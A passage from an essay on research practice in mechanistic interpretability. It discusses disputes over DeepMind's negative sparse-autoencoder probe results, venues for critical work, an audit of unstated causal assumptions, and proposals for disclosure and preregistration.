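Sam Marks, who had led the experiment on auditing a model with a hidden objective, objected to DeepMind's interpretation. In his view, DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He argued that this hypothesis could be false even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand. A probe built on the SAE's units might then generalise no better than an ordinary one.

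A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The same person added that team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

The disagreement depends on what someone wants from an SAE. If the goal is to flag harmful prompts, linear probes are the right comparison, and the probes did better. If the goal is to learn which concepts a model uses, the test has a weakness because, as another commenter pointed out, people supplied the labels. A model might use a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to it, and an SAE that found this concept would score worse than a probe trained on the human one. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether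 it will refuse a request, so that the labels come from the model.

Marks proposed another test, in which a person reads the descriptions of SAE units and decides which ones a classifier may use. This uses the units' meanings, which automatic selection ignores. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar test on three datasets, using a language model to rank the units by relevance. Removing the less relevant units improved generalisation on two datasets, but the gains were small compared with the performance lost when the test data changed.

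A reader also objected to the choice of layer. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the ordinary methods worked best there, but the reader argued that a concept might have a clean SAE unit at another layer. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted that the choice favoured the ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

Later work fits a modest view of SAEs. SAE features did no better than neurons in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, although transcoders helped Anthropic find "Texas" as an intermediate step in its model's reasoning. Marks and the DeepMind team came to agree that SAEs resemble clustering methods, which can suggest hypotheses about data without revealing its true categories.

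### Where results appear

Negative results can appear at major conferences, as those of Kantamneni and colleagues did at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Their study used over a hundred datasets and a new evaluation procedure, whereas the DeepMind team judged its mixture of smaller findings unsuitable for a paper. Workshops also publish critical work. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, published the study by Huang, Geiger and colleagues that found high error rates in OpenAI's neuron descriptions.

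Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which lets it share partial results quickly. Kantamneni and Engels noted that one such result, an early comparison of SAE probes, used a single dataset and gave no margins of error. Company essays carry similar risks, although writers can revise them, as Cammarata did with his essay on clean neurons.

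Forums are more welcoming to unfinished and negative work. LessWrong's curators featured DeepMind's post partly because it reported negative results, and Kantamneni and Engels could correct theirs at the top of the page. But important results can go unnoticed in comments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes a comment by a researcher who retested the Mary and John circuit with causal scrubbing. The test recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, a much less favourable result than the published faithfulness score. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and someone who reads only the paper would not see them.

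Conferences have few ways to attach such criticism to a published paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that can retract a paper or publish a correction. One major conference, ICLR, allows public comments, but few people see them. Critics can publish elsewhere, but with less effect. When the online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, the critique received 2% as many citations as the paper.

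In one of their examples, a paper in *Nature* and two in conference proceedings reported that networks trained to track their own position develop representations like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in earlier work that these representations came from the researchers' design choices, not from the task. This criticism challenges the explanation of the result, even if rerunning the original code reproduces the patterns.

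Schaeffer and colleagues want a conference track for refutations and critiques, not only for failed reproductions. It would have its own peer review, in which the criticised researchers could take part, and it would also accept researchers' criticism of their own work. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about criticism after publication is scarce. Several of their examples are disputes in which they took part, so the examples are not a neutral sample.

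Such a track would help with refutations and failed replications of prominent papers, but less with null results and failed methods. DeepMind's result, for instance, mainly contradicted the team's own expectation that SAE probes would generalise better, and did not refute any particular paper.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

A paper can report every experiment and still omit the assumptions its conclusion depends on. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for identification assumptions in published work. These are conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. For example, concluding from activation patching that a network uses a certain pathway requires assuming that the patch did not switch on a different one.

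Lin and Liu deliberately chose ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, and one of them examined the papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more partly did so. Lin and Liu do not claim that these figures represent the field. Even if the sample had been random, finding no such section in ten papers would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 26% of all papers having one (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

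They then had two people code 30 papers and again reported that none had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, topic, venue and year. An abstract doesn't normally reveal whether the main text has such a section, so the second figure adds almost nothing to the first.

The coders also disagreed often. Lin and Liu report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

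κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| What the coders judged | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Disclosure of assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Presence of a test that could fail | 77% | 0.52 |
| Use of a score in place of stated assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

Going by the figures, the coders would have agreed on disclosure about 42% of the time by chance, so their 57% agreement is only a modest improvement. The researchers counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they settled disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers do not state their assumptions clearly. Unclear coding rules or too little information in the abstracts could equally explain it. High agreement that assumptions were missing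 would also have supported their case, so the level of agreement does not test it.

Some of Lin and Liu's descriptions don't match the papers. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the Mary and John circuit has 26, and the search for it covered many more. They also record no falsifiability test for that paper. But Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. Completeness is one of the assumptions Lin and Liu say the paper needed. They also fault the paper for not addressing a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised only later.

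These errors weaken the audit as a description of the field, but the argument for stating assumptions doesn't depend on the counts, as Lin and Liu say.

### Disclosure, preregistration and continuous review

Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. They also want the main text to list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For the Mary and John circuit, one assumption would be that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Readers need to know this because, as Zhang and Nanda showed, that measure misses heads that raise the scores of all names equally.

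Authors could avoid the requirement by using weaker words, such as replacing "this head causes the answer" with "this head is associated with the answer". The change would improve a paper if the evidence supports only an association, but would make it worse if the paper went on to recommend interventions that make sense only if the head is a cause.

Another objection is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs and readers would take them as proof of quality. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from routine text. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". Passing thresholds set in advance can do the same. McCann's main model passed three of four, but none of the four could have shown the proposed mechanism to be wrong. Reviewers therefore have to ask what result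 would have led to a failure, which takes more expertise than checking that a section exists.

Disclosure also doesn't prevent selective reporting. An author can list every assumption behind a successful analysis and leave out six other analyses that failed. Preregistration addresses this problem better because it fixes the hypothesis, the analysis and the criterion for success before the researcher sees the results. But it works only if someone compares the paper with the plan and researchers report registered studies that fail.

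Interpretability researchers can explore first and preregister afterward, which addresses the objection from some researchers that the field is too young for fixed rules. The field does need exploration, and nobody could have preregistered the discovery that a unit for question marks was separating DeepMind's training sets. But a researcher can search freely in one set of prompts, write down the resulting claim, and test it on prompts that were not used in the search. Kantamneni and Engels followed a similar sequence, although they did not describe it as preregistration. Their two-week project produced a promising claim, and a stricter procedure on more datasets overturned it.

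Researchers should also state in their plan what a failed prediction would mean. The DeepMind team predicted that SAE probes would generalise better, but after the prediction failed, they were unsure whether the theory behind SAEs had implied it. Writing out their reasoning beforehand might have revealed this problem, or led them to choose a task on which a good SAE should clearly do better.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, which appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, proposes guidelines that change as evidence accumulates. Researchers would debate each rule on a public page, with links to the experiments for and against it. Public profiles would give people credit for reviews, replications and negative results that are too small for a paper. The guidelines would set minimal requirements, to leave room for new methods, and these would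 be one consideration among many.

This answers part of the objection about exploration, because a rule that turned out to be wrong could be dropped without waiting for a new edition. It is less clear who would do the work, since the platform had no user base when the paper appeared and its value depends on experts spending time on it. Votes could also favour popular opinions over correct ones. The paper suggests letting readers filter by verified experts, or having a language model check whether an argument is logically justified, but it doesn't test either idea.

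The platform's most practical feature is that it warns people who relied on a claim that was later withdrawn. Such a warning could have helped when DeepMind's post repeated a claim that SAE probes had an advantage, which Kantamneni and Engels had already retracted. A conference or forum could send the same warning to anyone who cites a corrected paper, so a separate platform may not be necessary.
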